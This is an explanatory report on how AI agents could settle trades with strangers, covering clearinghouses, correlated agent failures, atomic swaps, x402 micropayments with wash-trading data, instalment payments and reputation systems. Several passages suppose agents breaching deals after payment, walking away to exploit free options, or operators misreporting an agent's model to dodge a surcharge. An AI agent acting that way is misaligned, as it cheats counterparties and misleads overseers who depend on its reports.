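The government had prepared a HK$2 billion loan over the weekend, partly to protect the stock market. Half the money came from public funds and half from the guarantor's shareholders and the brokers. Many traders who had sold futures also owned the matching shares, worth an estimated HK$5–6 billion, and might have dumped them if the futures had become worthless. As part of the rescue, these traders promised to keep the shares. After Monday's fall, the government and three banks arranged a second HK$2 billion, which nobody had to use. The guarantor drew HK$1.795 billion of the first loan,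 about 80 times its original resources. The Provisional Legislative Council's *Current status of the "Life Boat Loan"* (1997) reports that the guarantor had repaid the loan with interest by June 1995, using a levy on trading and money recovered from defaulters.

The guarantee could work only if prices moved in small steps and the market stayed open, and both conditions failed in the same week. BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) lists Hong Kong as one of three clearinghouse failures in the preceding 50 years. The others were in Paris in 1974 and Kuala Lumpur in 1983, and unpaid margin calls set off all three.

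Davison's committee recommended making the clearing house part of the exchange and backing the guarantee with a fund of members' contributions. It did not think any system could or should prevent every failure. Even in 2011, HKEX, which now runs both exchanges, proposed to test its futures fund against a 20% move in the index, much smaller than the fall in 1987.

### Which agent promises would fit

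LCH could value Lehman's swaps every day and find other banks to take them. A clearinghouse for AI agents would likewise need obligations in standard units, a market price for each, and another supplier who could take over soon. Some of the things agents buy nearly meet these conditions.

| What the agent buys | Standard unit | Market price | Quick replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on a common AI chip | One hour | Rental index | Usually, unless chips are scarce |
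| Calls to a widely sold data feed | One call | Sellers' price lists | If another seller has the same data |
| A heavily traded token | One token | Continuous | Within seconds |
| A rarely traded token | One token | Unreliable | Difficult for large amounts |
| Cleaning of one client's data | None | None | Someone must start again |

Computing time is furthest along. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes futures on the rental price of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the B200, which CME's clearinghouse would clear. Each contract covers one chip for a month (730 hours) and pays out in cash, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. CME planned to start trading on 5 October 2026, subject to review by the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator. Campbell, in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, reported that approval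 would not come in time. On 23 October CME's chief executive still hoped for approval, according to Basar (2026) in *CME on Track for Record Year*. By then the regulator had asked the industry for its views on such contracts. Srinivasan (2026), in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, reported that by 29 October it had received more than 100 responses and exchanges were still preparing to launch.

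A contract of this kind protects an agent against replacement cost. If an agent has bought a month of chip time in advance at $2.00 an hour and the price rises to $2.60, it receives $438 and can rent from anyone at the new price for a net cost of $2.00 an hour. The clearinghouse never handles chip time, and the protection holds even if the agent's usual supplier has gone out of business. However, the cash does not guarantee that the agent can rent a chip, because every data centre may be full.

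Data calls meet the conditions less often than they seem to. Two weather services may both charge a cent a call but return different forecasts. If the feeds are identical, an agent can usually switch sellers after losing a few cents, so clearing is hardly worth its cost. Clearing would make more sense for a large order placed months ahead. Heavily traded tokens suit clearing, but a large holding of an obscure token would leave the clearinghouse unable to sell at the quoted price, as Nasdaq was with Aas.

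The dataset sale meets none of these conditions. A half-cleaned file has no daily price, so the clearinghouse couldn't calculate variation margin. If the seller stopped work, the clearinghouse would have to hire someone else to start again, for a fee nobody could know in advance. It might also have to decide whether the seller had defaulted.

Membership is harder to arrange than the contracts. The member would have to be the agent's principal or a broker, who would be liable for the agent's losses. Hong Kong's brokers had this liability when their customers defaulted. A clearinghouse would therefore need brokers to collect margin from each agent before it trades, and to have enough capital to pay when an agent can't. According to the BIS survey of failures, a trading error at a small Korean broker in 2013 cost the other members of its clearinghouse more than $40 million. A faulty agent could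 make a similar error.

Agents would have the advantage of speed. Software can pay a margin call at any hour, and if the clearinghouse could also replace a failed seller within an hour, *t* in the formula would fall from two days to an hour. The data centre's margin would drop from $165 to about $24. The smaller margin would be safe only if other sellers were ready to step in within that hour.

### Agents that fail together

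A default fund is much smaller than the sum of what members could lose, because only a few members are expected to fail at once. McLaughlin and Berndsen (2021), in *Why Is a CCP failure very unlikely?*, write that clearinghouses can generally withstand at least the simultaneous default of their two largest members. That is a reasonable basis for sizing the fund when members are banks with different owners, staff and strategies. But hundreds of agents with different principals may all run on the same AI model, and a single fault in it could affect all of them.

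Suppose a fund can absorb two failures among 100 agents of equal size, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the agents fail independently, three or more will fail on the same day about once in 18 years. But if 60 of them run on one model and fail only when that model has a fault, which also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening on any given day, all 60 will fail together about once every 1,000 days, or less than three years. The loss will then be 30 times what the fund can absorb. Each agent is as reliable as before, so looking at their records separately would not reveal the difference.

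The damage depends on what the agents have bought and sold. If 30 of the 60 had bought computing time and the other 30 had sold the same amount, their positions would cancel and the clearinghouse would have little to replace. A shared model makes this less likely, since agents that interpret news in the same way may well take the same side. Sharing a model could also leave the clearinghouse without bidders. LCH relied on healthy members to hedge and buy Lehman's swaps, and a fault in a popular model might disable many of the members that would otherwise do this.

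Agents that act alike at the same time can cause trouble even if none of them is faulty. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an IMF note (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), warns that agents with similar models and goals may send payments simultaneously. Banks and payment systems would then need more cash during the day, and some payments could be late or fail. This would hurt payment companies and their customers as well as the agents' principals. The note draws on earlier work about herding in financial markets and reports no measurements of its own. It also observes that a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so agents on one model need not all do the same thing. That variation might spread out small errors, but it would help much less with a mistake that the model makes almost every time.

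Human markets provide firmer evidence that members can come under strain together. *Clearing risks in OTC derivatives markets* reports that five clearinghouses called for about $27 billion in margin in the days after Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, five times the previous year's daily average. Banks met those calls without serious trouble. The article also describes how such calls could do damage in a worse market, where banks sell assets to raise cash, the sales push prices down, and the clearinghouse then calls for more margin. Agents that all chose to sell the same token first could repeat that cycle within minutes. In Hong Kong, one price fall had already left many brokers short of money at once, though they shared no software. These cases don't show how often agents running on the same model would come under strain together.

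A clearinghouse could respond by counting all the agents on one model as a single member. If 60 agents use the model and each could lose 1 million beyond its margin, the fund would need 60 million for that model instead of 2 million for the two largest agents. Those agents would then save nothing by sharing losses, because they would have to pay in the full amount they could lose. Limiting how many agents may use one model would be cheaper. With at most 10 agents on each model, the fund would need 20 million to survive the failure of any two models.

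The clearinghouse could also ask for more margin from agents that run on a model that many others use. An extra 1 million from each of the 60 would raise the same 60 million, but the money would come from the agents that create the risk. Nasdaq similarly moved the cost of large positions onto their owners in 2018. The extra margin would also give principals a reason to pick a less common model. The drawback, as with any stake, is the cost to honest agents.

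Stress tests could help set these charges, and they might work better for agents than for banks. A clearinghouse could run copies of an agent thousands of times through a sudden price fall or a false news report and count how many sell, which it can't do with a bank's trading floor. The results would cover only the shocks the testers had thought of, and Nasdaq's record back to 2011 contained nothing like the move that ruined Aas.

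Davidovic and Tourpe, who write about payment systems rather than clearinghouses, favour human approval for large or risky payments, real-time monitoring, and controls that can slow agents down or stop them in stages. They don't propose limits per model or extra margin. They acknowledge that waiting for a person can hold up payments on which others depend. This would be a serious problem for margin calls, because a member defaults if its payment is still awaiting approval after the deadline.

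Every remedy based on an agent's model requires the clearinghouse to know which model that agent runs. An operator could switch models overnight or misreport its model to avoid a surcharge. Products with different names may use the same underlying model, and agents on different models may rely on the same price feed. A clearinghouse that counted only product names could therefore consider its risks well spread even though most of its members could fail together.

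## Atomic swaps: exchange without a third party

Two agents with coins on separate blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly, have no operator like CLS that keeps both sets of accounts. The computer scientists Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that exchanging messages alone can't guarantee a fair trade. An atomic swap avoids this problem by locking the coins on both ledgers until either both transfers go ahead or neither does.

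### The last message

Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner outline the proof in *Fair Exchange*. Suppose agents A and B want to trade two files and neither trusts the other. The exchange has to end, so some message from B must complete A's copy. B will send that message only if it already has everything it needs from A. But then B can withhold the message and end up with both files. Adding more messages only changes which one B withholds.

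The proof applies when a single message takes a party from knowing nothing useful to knowing everything. *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) avoids such a message by having the two sides take turns revealing their secrets one bit at a time. Each side has already received half of the other's secrets, and the sender doesn't know which half, so the receiver is very likely to detect false bits. If one side stops early, it is at most one bit ahead, and the other needs about twice as much computation as it does to guess the remaining bits.

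This is fair only if both sides have similar computing power. Suppose B can test a trillion keys a second and A only a billion. If B stops when it has 60 bits left to guess and A has 61, B will finish within two weeks, while A may need 73 years. An agent has no easy way to find out how much computing power its counterparty can rent.

### A third party on call

The simplest remedy is a third party that receives both files, checks them and passes them on. But it has to handle every exchange, and trade stops whenever it is offline. *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, describes a protocol that involves the third party only when something goes wrong. For example, A might want to swap an electronic cheque for B's airline ticket, both of which are digital signatures.

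1. A sends B the cheque in an encrypted form that only the third party can open, and proves that the right cheque is inside.
2. B checks the proof and sends A the ticket in the same form.
3. A sends the cheque unencrypted.
4. B sends the ticket unencrypted.

If B stops after step 3, the third party opens the encrypted ticket for A. If B stops after step 1, A can cancel the exchange, and the third party then refuses to open the cheque. If B reaches the third party before A does, it has to hand in the ticket to get the cheque, so A can still collect the ticket.

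The proof takes only a few kilobytes and consists of 40 random checks, which a false cheque would pass about once in a trillion attempts. Neither agent can keep the other waiting, because either can end the exchange by contacting the third party. Earlier versions relied on time limits, which left one side stuck if they were long and open to cheating if short.

The method works less well for money. Pagnia and colleagues point out that an electronic coin may be worthless by the time the third party opens it, because its owner has already spent it elsewhere. A blockchain can prevent this by locking the coin in advance.

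### Two locks and one secret

A hash function turns any data into a short code, called its hash. Nobody can feasibly work out the data from the hash. A hash time-locked contract uses a hash to lock coins on a blockchain. The recipient gets the coins by submitting the data behind the hash before a deadline. After the deadline, the owner can take them back. According to *4-Swap* (2025), Tier Nolan introduced swaps based on this idea on a Bitcoin forum in 2013.

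Suppose A has red coins on one blockchain and wants B's blue coins, which are on another. With the default deadlines described by Han, Lin and Yu (2019), in *On the optionality and fairness of Atomic Swaps*, the swap goes as follows:

1. A picks a random secret and computes its hash. It locks its red coins so that B can claim them with the secret within 48 hours.
2. B checks A's lock, copies the hash from it, and locks its blue coins so that A can claim them with the same secret within 24 hours.
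3. A claims the blue coins by submitting the secret, which makes the secret public.
4. B reads the secret and uses it to claim the red coins.

If A never reveals the secret, B takes back its blue coins after 24 hours and A takes back its red coins after 48. This is consistent with Even and Yacobi's result because the agents no longer rely on messages alone. The two blockchains serve as the third party by holding the coins, checking the secret and enforcing the deadlines.

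A's refund has to come later than B's. If both locks expired after 24 hours, A could claim the blue coins in the last minute and then take back its red coins before B's claim went through. The gap between the two refunds gives B time to see the secret and use it to claim the red coins. *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (Herlihy, 2018) gives the general rule for swaps in which one party holds the secret. For every other party, the lock on the assets it will receive must outlast the lock on the assets it gives up by at least Δ, the time allowed for noticing and responding to a change on a blockchain.

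The same rule covers longer chains. Suppose A pays B, B pays C and C pays A, with A holding the secret. A claims from C, which lets C claim from B and then B claim from A. If each step needs 24 hours, C's lock must last 24 hours, B's 48 and A's 72. Each extra agent adds a day to the time A's coins could be locked.

### Missing a deadline

If B goes offline after step 2 and stays offline until the 48 hours are over, A can take the blue coins and then recover its red ones. A can also lose both if it submits the secret too late, because B may already have taken back the blue coins and can then use the secret to claim the red ones. An agent that misses its deadline therefore faces the full settlement risk that the swap was supposed to remove. Han and colleagues blame the agent that was late, since it had at least 24 hours to act.

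Some delays are outside an agent's control because blockchains don't share a clock and new blocks arrive at irregular intervals. The best evidence on how often these delays cause trouble comes from Lightning, a payment network that uses the same kind of lock on Bitcoin. *What Does It Cost to Force-Close a Lightning Channel?* (2026) examined 70,808 refunds from channels that had closed with payments still locked. In every year, the median refund went through one to three blocks (roughly 10 to 30 minutes) after the deadline. Most claims made with the secret came early, but in most years 1.0–2.4% arrived at or after the deadline, when the other side could already take the money back.

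Delays were longest when Bitcoin was busy and fees were high. In those periods, 30.5% of refunds from older channels were more than 40 blocks (almost seven hours) late. In newer channels, where users can add to the fee afterwards, 20.6% were that late. These payments were on a single blockchain, whereas a swap depends on two. A 24-hour gap would have covered a seven-hour delay, but a one-hour gap would not.

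An opponent can also cause delays deliberately. On Lightning, it can keep pushing a refund out of the queue of waiting transactions until a related deadline has passed. The study found no losses matching the pattern such an attack would leave. In a swap, A could instead bribe miners, who add transactions to the blockchain, to ignore B's claim until A's refund becomes available. *Rapidash* presents a swap in which such a bribe doesn't pay unless the colluding group controls all the mining power. The paper starts from a secure single payment and reports that simply combining two of them does not make a secure swap.

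### An option that nobody pays for

Even if both agents meet every deadline, the swap favours A. Suppose each side locks coins worth 100. A can wait up to 24 hours before deciding whether to reveal the secret, while B can't withdraw. By the end of that time, the blue coins have risen or fallen by 5, with equal probability, and the red coins are still worth 100. The table shows what each agent gains compared with keeping its own coins.

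| Blue coins now worth | A's choice | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | Reveal the secret | +5 | −5 |
| 95 | Walk away | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | +2.50 | −2.50 |

If A had to complete the swap, it would lose 5 whenever the blue coins fell, B would gain 5, and each would break even on average. Being able to walk away is therefore worth 2.50 to A, at B's expense. This right is called an option. The buyer of an option normally pays the seller a fee, called the premium, but here A pays nothing. B's loss is a replacement cost that A can choose to cause.

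If price changes follow a bell curve, the option is worth about

0.4 × *σ* × √*t* × *size*

where *σ* is again the standard deviation of the daily price change and *t* is now the waiting time in days. With a *σ* of 5%, an option on coins worth 100 is worth about 2 for a full day and 0.41 for an hour.

Han and colleagues estimated the option's value from the prices of eight pairs of cryptocurrencies between May 2018 and May 2019. Using a standard option-pricing model, they found that a one-day option was worth about 1% to 2.3% of the coins in the swap, compared with about 0.3% for stock indices and ordinary currencies. They assumed that transactions take almost no time compared with the swap's deadlines, and they did not observe how traders used the option in real swaps. The value would be lower in a year when prices moved less.

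B also has a choice. After A has locked its red coins, B can look at the price and decide not to lock the blue coins if they have risen. A then has to wait for its refund. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps with HTLCs* (Xu, Ackerer and Dubovitskaya, 2020) models both decisions. Its agents act as soon as their turn comes, pay no fees and know each other's preferences. They discount what they will receive by 1% for each hour of waiting, and they value a completed swap at 30% more than the coins alone. This "success premium" covers a preference for the other coin and concern for reputation. Ignoring the discount for waiting, A would complete a swap as long as the blue coins were worth at least 77, because 77 plus 30% is about 100.

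In this model, A starts a swap only if the agreed price is within 25% of the market price. Swaps succeed less often when prices are more volatile or transactions take longer to confirm. If either agent's bonus is too small, no swap starts at all. But the model assumes a very unstable market, with volatility of 10% an hour, or about 49% a day. The largest one-day moves in Han's data were between 8% and 25%. The directions of these effects are therefore more reliable than the thresholds.

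*Towards faster settlement in HTLC-based Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps* (2022) adds delays to the model and finds that swaps succeed at least 90% of the time in some conditions, but that the success rate falls sharply as either side takes longer. If both sides might wait until just before their deadlines, an agent does better to stay out of the swap than to lock up its coins for a day.

### Charging for the option

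B could ask A for a deposit. In one version of the remedy that Han and colleagues propose, A gets the deposit back if it completes the swap, and B keeps it if A walks away. In the example above, A would still walk away from a deposit of 2 when the blue coins fell by 5, because completing the swap would lose it 5. The deposit would partly compensate B, however, and cut A's average advantage from 2.50 to 1.50. A deposit of more than 5 would make A complete the swap. In another version, B keeps the payment whether or not A completes the swap. A payment of 2.50 would then make the deal even on average, but A would still be free to walk away.

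A small payment can be a fair price for A's option to walk away without making the swap reliable. *Failure is (literally) an Option* (2021) suggests that a premium of 2% is often appropriate. If A pays this as a refundable deposit, A still has reason to walk away whenever the price falls by more than 2%. An agent that needs the trade to happen should ask for a deposit large enough to cover the biggest price move it expects before the deadline.

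Deposits have costs of their own:

- A has to post the deposit in blue coins, which it may not own yet. It would have to buy some first or do a smaller swap without a deposit.
- Someone has to lock a deposit first, and the other side can walk away at that point too. The sum at risk is smaller, but the extra steps take time.
- Bitcoin would need a new instruction to support Han's design, whereas Ethereum, a blockchain that runs more general programs, could support it as it stood. *4-Swap* combines the deposits with the coins and needs only four transactions, the usual number for a swap without deposits.
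- A deposit as large as the trade itself would deter almost any withdrawal, but an agent could then swap only about half of its coins at once.

Xu and colleagues also model swaps in which each side posts a deposit and forfeits it to the other side if it walks away. Larger deposits make swaps succeed more often. However, this scheme needs a trusted service that watches both blockchains and decides who withdrew, and they knew of none that could do this. The trading platform Bisq uses a human arbitrator instead. Members of the Bisq community told Xu and colleagues that 3–5% of trades fail and go to arbitration even though traders post deposits, and that the share rises when prices are volatile.

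The agents could instead change the terms of the swap. In another of Xu's models, B decides how many blue coins to lock after seeing the latest price. More swaps then succeed because B can adjust its offer rather than withdraw, but A no longer knows in advance how many blue coins it will receive. *Transferable Cross-Chain Options* (2022) describes a way for the option's holder to trade it to someone else.

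Shorter deadlines would reduce the option's value without requiring a deposit. An AI agent can respond within seconds, so it doesn't need a day to decide. But the blockchain limits how short the deadlines can be, because transactions have to go through in time even when it is busy. The delays on Lightning suggest that a one-hour gap would be risky during congestion, which a sharp price move could easily cause.

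### Coins, files and work

Agents swapping coins can leave the routine steps to simple software. Once B has locked its coins, it only has to watch for the secret and submit its claim. This needs no judgement, so a small program can do it at any hour, with copies on several machines in case one fails. The program should not depend on the language model that negotiated the swap, because B could then lose both sets of coins if the model's provider had an outage.

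Agents will probably use the free option more than people do. A human trader may complete a slightly unprofitable swap out of habit or to protect their reputation. A program that compares the two prices every second will detect each chance to gain by walking away, and it may have little reputation to protect. In Xu's model, such agents have almost no success premium, so they may never start a swap. An agent should therefore assume that a stranger will use the option, and either charge for it or refuse the trade.

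Agents can also use the locks to sell a file, which takes only one blockchain. The seller sends the encrypted file, and the buyer locks the payment against the hash of the decryption key. To collect the money, the seller has to reveal the key. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) uses this method to let agents buy documents. The seller can walk away because it holds the key, but it seldom has a reason to, since it can sell another copy to someone else. If the seller does disappear, the main harm to the buyer is that its money stays locked until the deadline.

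A working key doesn't prove that the file is any good. A dishonest seller could encrypt random text and sell a key that opens it. If a trusted source has published the hash of the right file, the seller can prove that the encrypted file matches it. Pagnia and colleagues give the example of a widely used software package, though this check fails if each copy contains its own serial number. They add that nobody can formally verify a promise such as "high performance". Simple tests are also easy to cheat. If a buyer's program accepts any text that contains certain keywords, the seller can put those keywords in a worthless text.

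In the dataset sale, nobody can publish the hash of the cleaned file in advance, because the file doesn't exist yet. The seller could clean the data, encrypt the result and prove that it passes an agreed test, such as having no duplicate rows. Payment and delivery would then happen together. But unless the buyer locked the money at the start, the seller would do 60 worth of work with no money locked. The test might also miss most of what makes the cleaning good.

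*A402* (2026) extends the idea from files to services that agents buy from one another. The buyer's side locks the payment, and the seller runs the service on protected hardware that can confirm what it ran. The seller can't produce a valid request for payment without running the service, and can't collect the money without revealing a secret that also releases the result. If the seller doesn't respond, the lock expires. The buyer has to trust the hardware, but no longer has to trust the seller to do the work or deliver it. The buyer still bears the risk of poor work, because the seller receives the full price even if the agreed program runs and writes a bad report.

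## x402: paying first in small amounts

In x402, the most widely used payment protocol for AI agents, the buyer pays first and limits its risk by paying very little at a time. The protocol has no locks like those in an atomic swap. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that went almost unused for nearly three decades. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, introduced x402 in May 2025. A foundation to run it started in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

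### One request, one payment

Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs one cent. Following the sequence in the documentation of Polygon, a blockchain network that supports x402, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent sends the weather server an ordinary web request.
2. The server replies "402 Payment Required" and states the price, the currency, the blockchain and the address to pay.
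3. The agent signs a payment order for that amount and sends its request again with the order attached. The order has an expiry time and a number that works only once.
4. The server passes the order to a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain on the server's behalf. The facilitator checks the signature and the buyer's balance.
5. The facilitator submits the order to the blockchain, which moves the money from the buyer to the seller. The currency is usually USDC, a token designed to stay worth one dollar.
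6. The server sends the forecast with a receipt.

The facilitator never holds the money, as Cloudflare notes in its developer guide. A dishonest server can therefore collect the cent in step 5 and skip step 6. The buyer's signature shows only that the agent's wallet agreed to pay, not that the forecast arrived or that the principal wanted one.

*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) compares the three kinds of payment that x402 offers. In the basic kind, the buyer pays the advertised price. In the second, the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges for the usage it has counted. In the third, the buyer deposits money once and signs a voucher for each request, and the seller cashes the vouchers in batches. None includes a hold that lapses if the seller fails to deliver. The basic payment is irreversible, so a refund is a new payment that the seller has to make. Other standards, such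 as ERC-8183, add escrow.

Small payments limit how much a buyer can lose. An agent that pays a cent and gets nothing has lost only a cent and can go to another seller. Its total loss is the price of a call times the number of calls it makes before it notices. An agent buying forecasts would notice a missing one at once, but if the forecasts are made up and it checks them only after 5,000 one-cent calls, it could lose $50. Small payments also leave victims with little reason to complain, even though a seller that takes one cent from each of 100,000 agents collects $1,000.

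### Failures on both sides

Sellers can lose too, because many servers do the work between steps 4 and 5. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) describes a server that checks the payment order, does the work and only then requests the transfer. This saves time, but if the transfer fails, the seller isn't paid for the work. Li, Wang and Wang ran over 25,000 payment requests on test systems for *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026). Even with honest facilitators, up to 5.18% ended in delivery without final payment when the server didn't wait for blockchain confirmation. Some servers also failed to record which orders they had already accepted, and in one live test a single payment bought 248 deliveries.

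The opposite failure also occurred on a test network, when an outsider submitted a buyer's signed order before the facilitator did. This used up the order, so the server replied "402" again even though the buyer had already paid.

According to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another weakness is that the order names the amount and the payee but not the item. A carelessly built server may therefore accept an order signed for one item as payment for another at the same price.

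Better software can fix most of these problems. A server that records every order and waits for final settlement before it starts work runs almost no risk of going unpaid. But waiting slows the sale, and the buyer remains just as exposed as before.

### How much of the trade is real

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by the analytics company Chainalysis of x402 payments on Base, the blockchain that carries most of them. The running total rose from about 1,500 in the middle of 2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, and over 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents. TRM Labs, another analytics company, found 198.9 million payments on three blockchains, worth $52.7 million in total. The average was about 26 cents, pulled up by a minority of larger payments.

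Many of these payments did not come from customers. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million payments made on Base in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. They traced where each wallet got its money and where the money went afterwards.

| Payment | Share of payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a wallet to itself, or around a closed loop | 21% | $23.9 million | 82 cents |
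| Between other wallets that appear linked | 64% | $7.4 million | 9 cents |
| To a wallet with no known link to the payer | 15% | $12.8 million | 63 cents |
| All | 100% | $44.1 million | 32 cents |

The first row is wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to look busy. Three wallets paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of each other. The second row may include real business, such as a company settling among wallets it runs for many customers. Some of the third row may also be fake. A statistical model classified 88% of the payers in that row as behaving like wash traders, but honest agents also make identical small payments at regular intervals, so the model may have misclassified many of them.

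Wash trading costs its operators almost nothing because facilitators usually pay the blockchain fees, which came to an estimated $356,000 for the whole period, or about a quarter of a cent per payment. Public rankings sort services by number of payments, so operators have a reason to inflate the count. Payments fell sharply when the largest facilitator began charging a fee on 1 January 2026, although some large operators were also winding down that month.

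Growth has been uneven. November and December 2025 account for 78% of the payments in the study, yet the number of paying wallets fell from about 175,000 in October to 47,000 in December.

Estimates of the real trade vary widely. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 from apparently unrelated wallets to services in the main public catalogue. Their upper limit is $20.3 million, the sum of the second and third rows. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) traced $32,900 to listed sellers on Base over 30 days, measured on 12 October. Visa counted $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments up to April 2026, after removing the wash trades and tests it could identify. It calls the average payment a fraction of a cent, but its totals give an average of about 14 cents. Cryptorank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth* reports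 three estimates of 30-day volume: $24 million from the protocol's own site, about $3 million from the data company Allium and under $2 million from Artemis, another data company.

Whatever the true figure, the 138 million payments are weak evidence that strangers can safely pay each other first, because most of the payments on Base in the study were between wallets that probably had no reason to cheat each other.

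### A large job in small steps

Cleaning the dataset costs 100, far more than an agent would want to risk on a stranger. Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser studied this problem for automated negotiators in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems* (1995). Their answer was to divide the exchange so that, at every point, each side gains more by carrying on than by walking away. For a sale, this means

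remaining cost ≤ remaining payments ≤ remaining value

The seller continues if the remaining payments cover the cost of the remaining work, and the buyer continues if that work is worth more to it than those payments.

Suppose the dataset splits evenly into ten parts. Each part costs the seller 6 to clean and is worth 15 to the buyer, who pays 10 for it in advance. The table shows the seller's position just after certain payments.

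| Buyer has just paid for | Payments still to come | Cost of work still to do | Seller's gain from carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 90 | 60 | +30 |
| Part 5 | 50 | 36 | +14 |
| Part 8 | 20 | 18 | +2 |
| Part 9 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Part 10 | 0 | 6 | −6 |

From the ninth payment on, the seller gains more by leaving than by finishing the job. It profits most by delivering nine parts and leaving after the tenth payment. It then receives 100 for work that cost 54, so it makes 46 instead of the 40 it would make by finishing. The buyer has paid 100 for nine parts worth 135, so it is still ahead if nine clean parts are useful without the last. If the buyer needs the whole dataset, it may have paid 100 for nothing.

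A buyer that can work this out won't pay for part 10. The seller then has no reason to deliver part 9 once it's been paid, so the buyer won't pay for that either, and so on back to the first part, as in any sequence of trades with a known end. Using smaller parts doesn't solve this, because even with 100 parts the seller would save 0.60 by skipping the last one. If the buyer paid after each delivery instead, the buyer would gain by not paying for the last part. In a single deal, the rule can hold to the end only if the last step costs nothing, as when the seller has already cleaned the final part and only has to send a copy. But then the seller has done that work before being sure of payment.

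The prospect of another deal can make up for the seller's shortfall. The largest shortfall in the table is 6, so the seller will finish the job if it expects to lose at least 6 in future profits by breaching. Another sale like this one would earn it 40, so a 15% chance of a repeat order is enough. Without the split, the seller could keep the whole 100 and save 60 of work, so it would need to expect a loss of at least 60. Dividing the job into ten parts therefore cuts the future business needed by nine-tenths. But if the chance of another deal ever disappears, the unravelling starts again.

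Splitting the work into more parts would further reduce the amount at risk. With x402, 1,000 payments cost about $2.50 in fees, or a quarter of a cent each. But the buyer also has to check each part before paying for the next, and checking may cost far more than the fees. Some work, such as finding a single error in a program, can't be split.

### How many future deals deter a theft

Suppose a breach gains the seller *T* but costs it the next *n* deals, each of which would have earned it a profit of *g*. Later deals count for less because the money comes later and the deal may never happen. If each one is worth a fraction *δ* of the one before, the seller stays honest when

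*T* ≤ *g*(*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ⁿ)

With a profit of 40 per deal, this is how many deals a breach would have to cost the seller:

| Discount per deal | Gain from breach: 60 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (*δ* = 0.99) | 2 | 6 | 29 |
| 10% (*δ* = 0.9) | 2 | 8 | No number is enough |
| 30% (*δ* = 0.7) | 3 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 50% (*δ* = 0.5) | No number is enough | No number is enough | No number is enough |

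The gain of 60 comes from the work that the dataset seller avoids. The 1,000 could be money that an agent holds for a client. At a discount of 10% per deal, even an endless series of future deals is worth only 360 today, so no reputation could protect that money.

Few x402 sellers have much future business to lose. Among catalogue sellers on Base that had received at least one payment, Ling and colleagues found median lifetime earnings of $3.96. About 73% of all paying wallets were active on only one day. One agent may use several wallets, but these figures suggest many buyers never return to the same seller.

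Public ratings can help in such a market, because a seller that cheats one buyer may lose the others. They work only if buyers see honest ratings and the seller can't escape them by changing its name.

### The price of a new name

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed the second condition in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If new names are free, a cheat can start again as a newcomer, so it loses only the better treatment that buyers give established sellers. Buyers must therefore distrust all newcomers, including honest ones. Friedman and Resnick call this making newcomers pay their dues, and they show that no other arrangement can do much better while names remain free.

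In the dataset market, buyers could require every new seller to do its first job unpaid. A seller that cheated and changed its name would spend 60 on the unpaid job and miss the 40 it would have earned under its old name. At a discount of 10%, that loss of 100 on the next deal is worth 90 today, more than the 60 it gained by cheating. But an honest newcomer also has to spend 60 before it earns anything, and buyers need a way to stop each other from relying on unpaid first jobs to get data for free.

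Charging for names would have a similar effect. Friedman and Resnick also proposed that a trusted body issue each person one permanent name without revealing who held it. For AI agents, the names would have to belong to principals, because one principal can quickly create many agents.

### Ratings and receipts

ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, sets up three public registries. One gives each agent an identity that it can use on any platform, another stores ratings from clients, and the third records checks of an agent's work. A client can attach proof of payment to a rating, but the standard doesn't require it.

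The registries have filled quickly, mostly with records that contain little information. The tracking site behind ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* has processed about 1.68 million registrations, of which only 12% include a readable description of the agent. Ten addresses submitted 38% of the 817,827 ratings, an average of roughly 31,000 each. Of the 167,641 agents with any rating, 89% have only one rater. The ten addresses could belong to services that test agents automatically, so their ratings are not necessarily fake. But a buyer can learn little from a single rating from an unknown wallet, which may belong to the seller.

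Proof of payment would not make ratings much more reliable, because the buyer and seller may be the same person. In the x402 study, one group of wallets made 31.5 million payments to its own collecting wallet. The net cost was only $6,917, because nearly all the money went back to the wallet that had supplied it. Each payment could have supported a five-star rating for about a fiftieth of a cent.

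*PACT* (Sharma, 2026), a draft standard for contracts between agents, is meant to make a false history of deals more expensive to create. The buyer locks the payment with a facilitator, and the seller pledges a bond that it forfeits if someone proves a breach. The seller can deliver in parts, and the facilitator normally releases the money for each part on delivery. Anyone may then challenge the work before a deadline. After the last deadline, both sides sign a record of the deal, which becomes part of each agent's reputation. Software that follows the draft must not issue a record for a deal that didn't settle this way.

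Agents that deal often can lock up one larger sum, update a signed balance after each small job and settle only the net amount at the end. This makes instalments cheap, and the seller can see that it could lose the next job if it doesn't deliver the current one.

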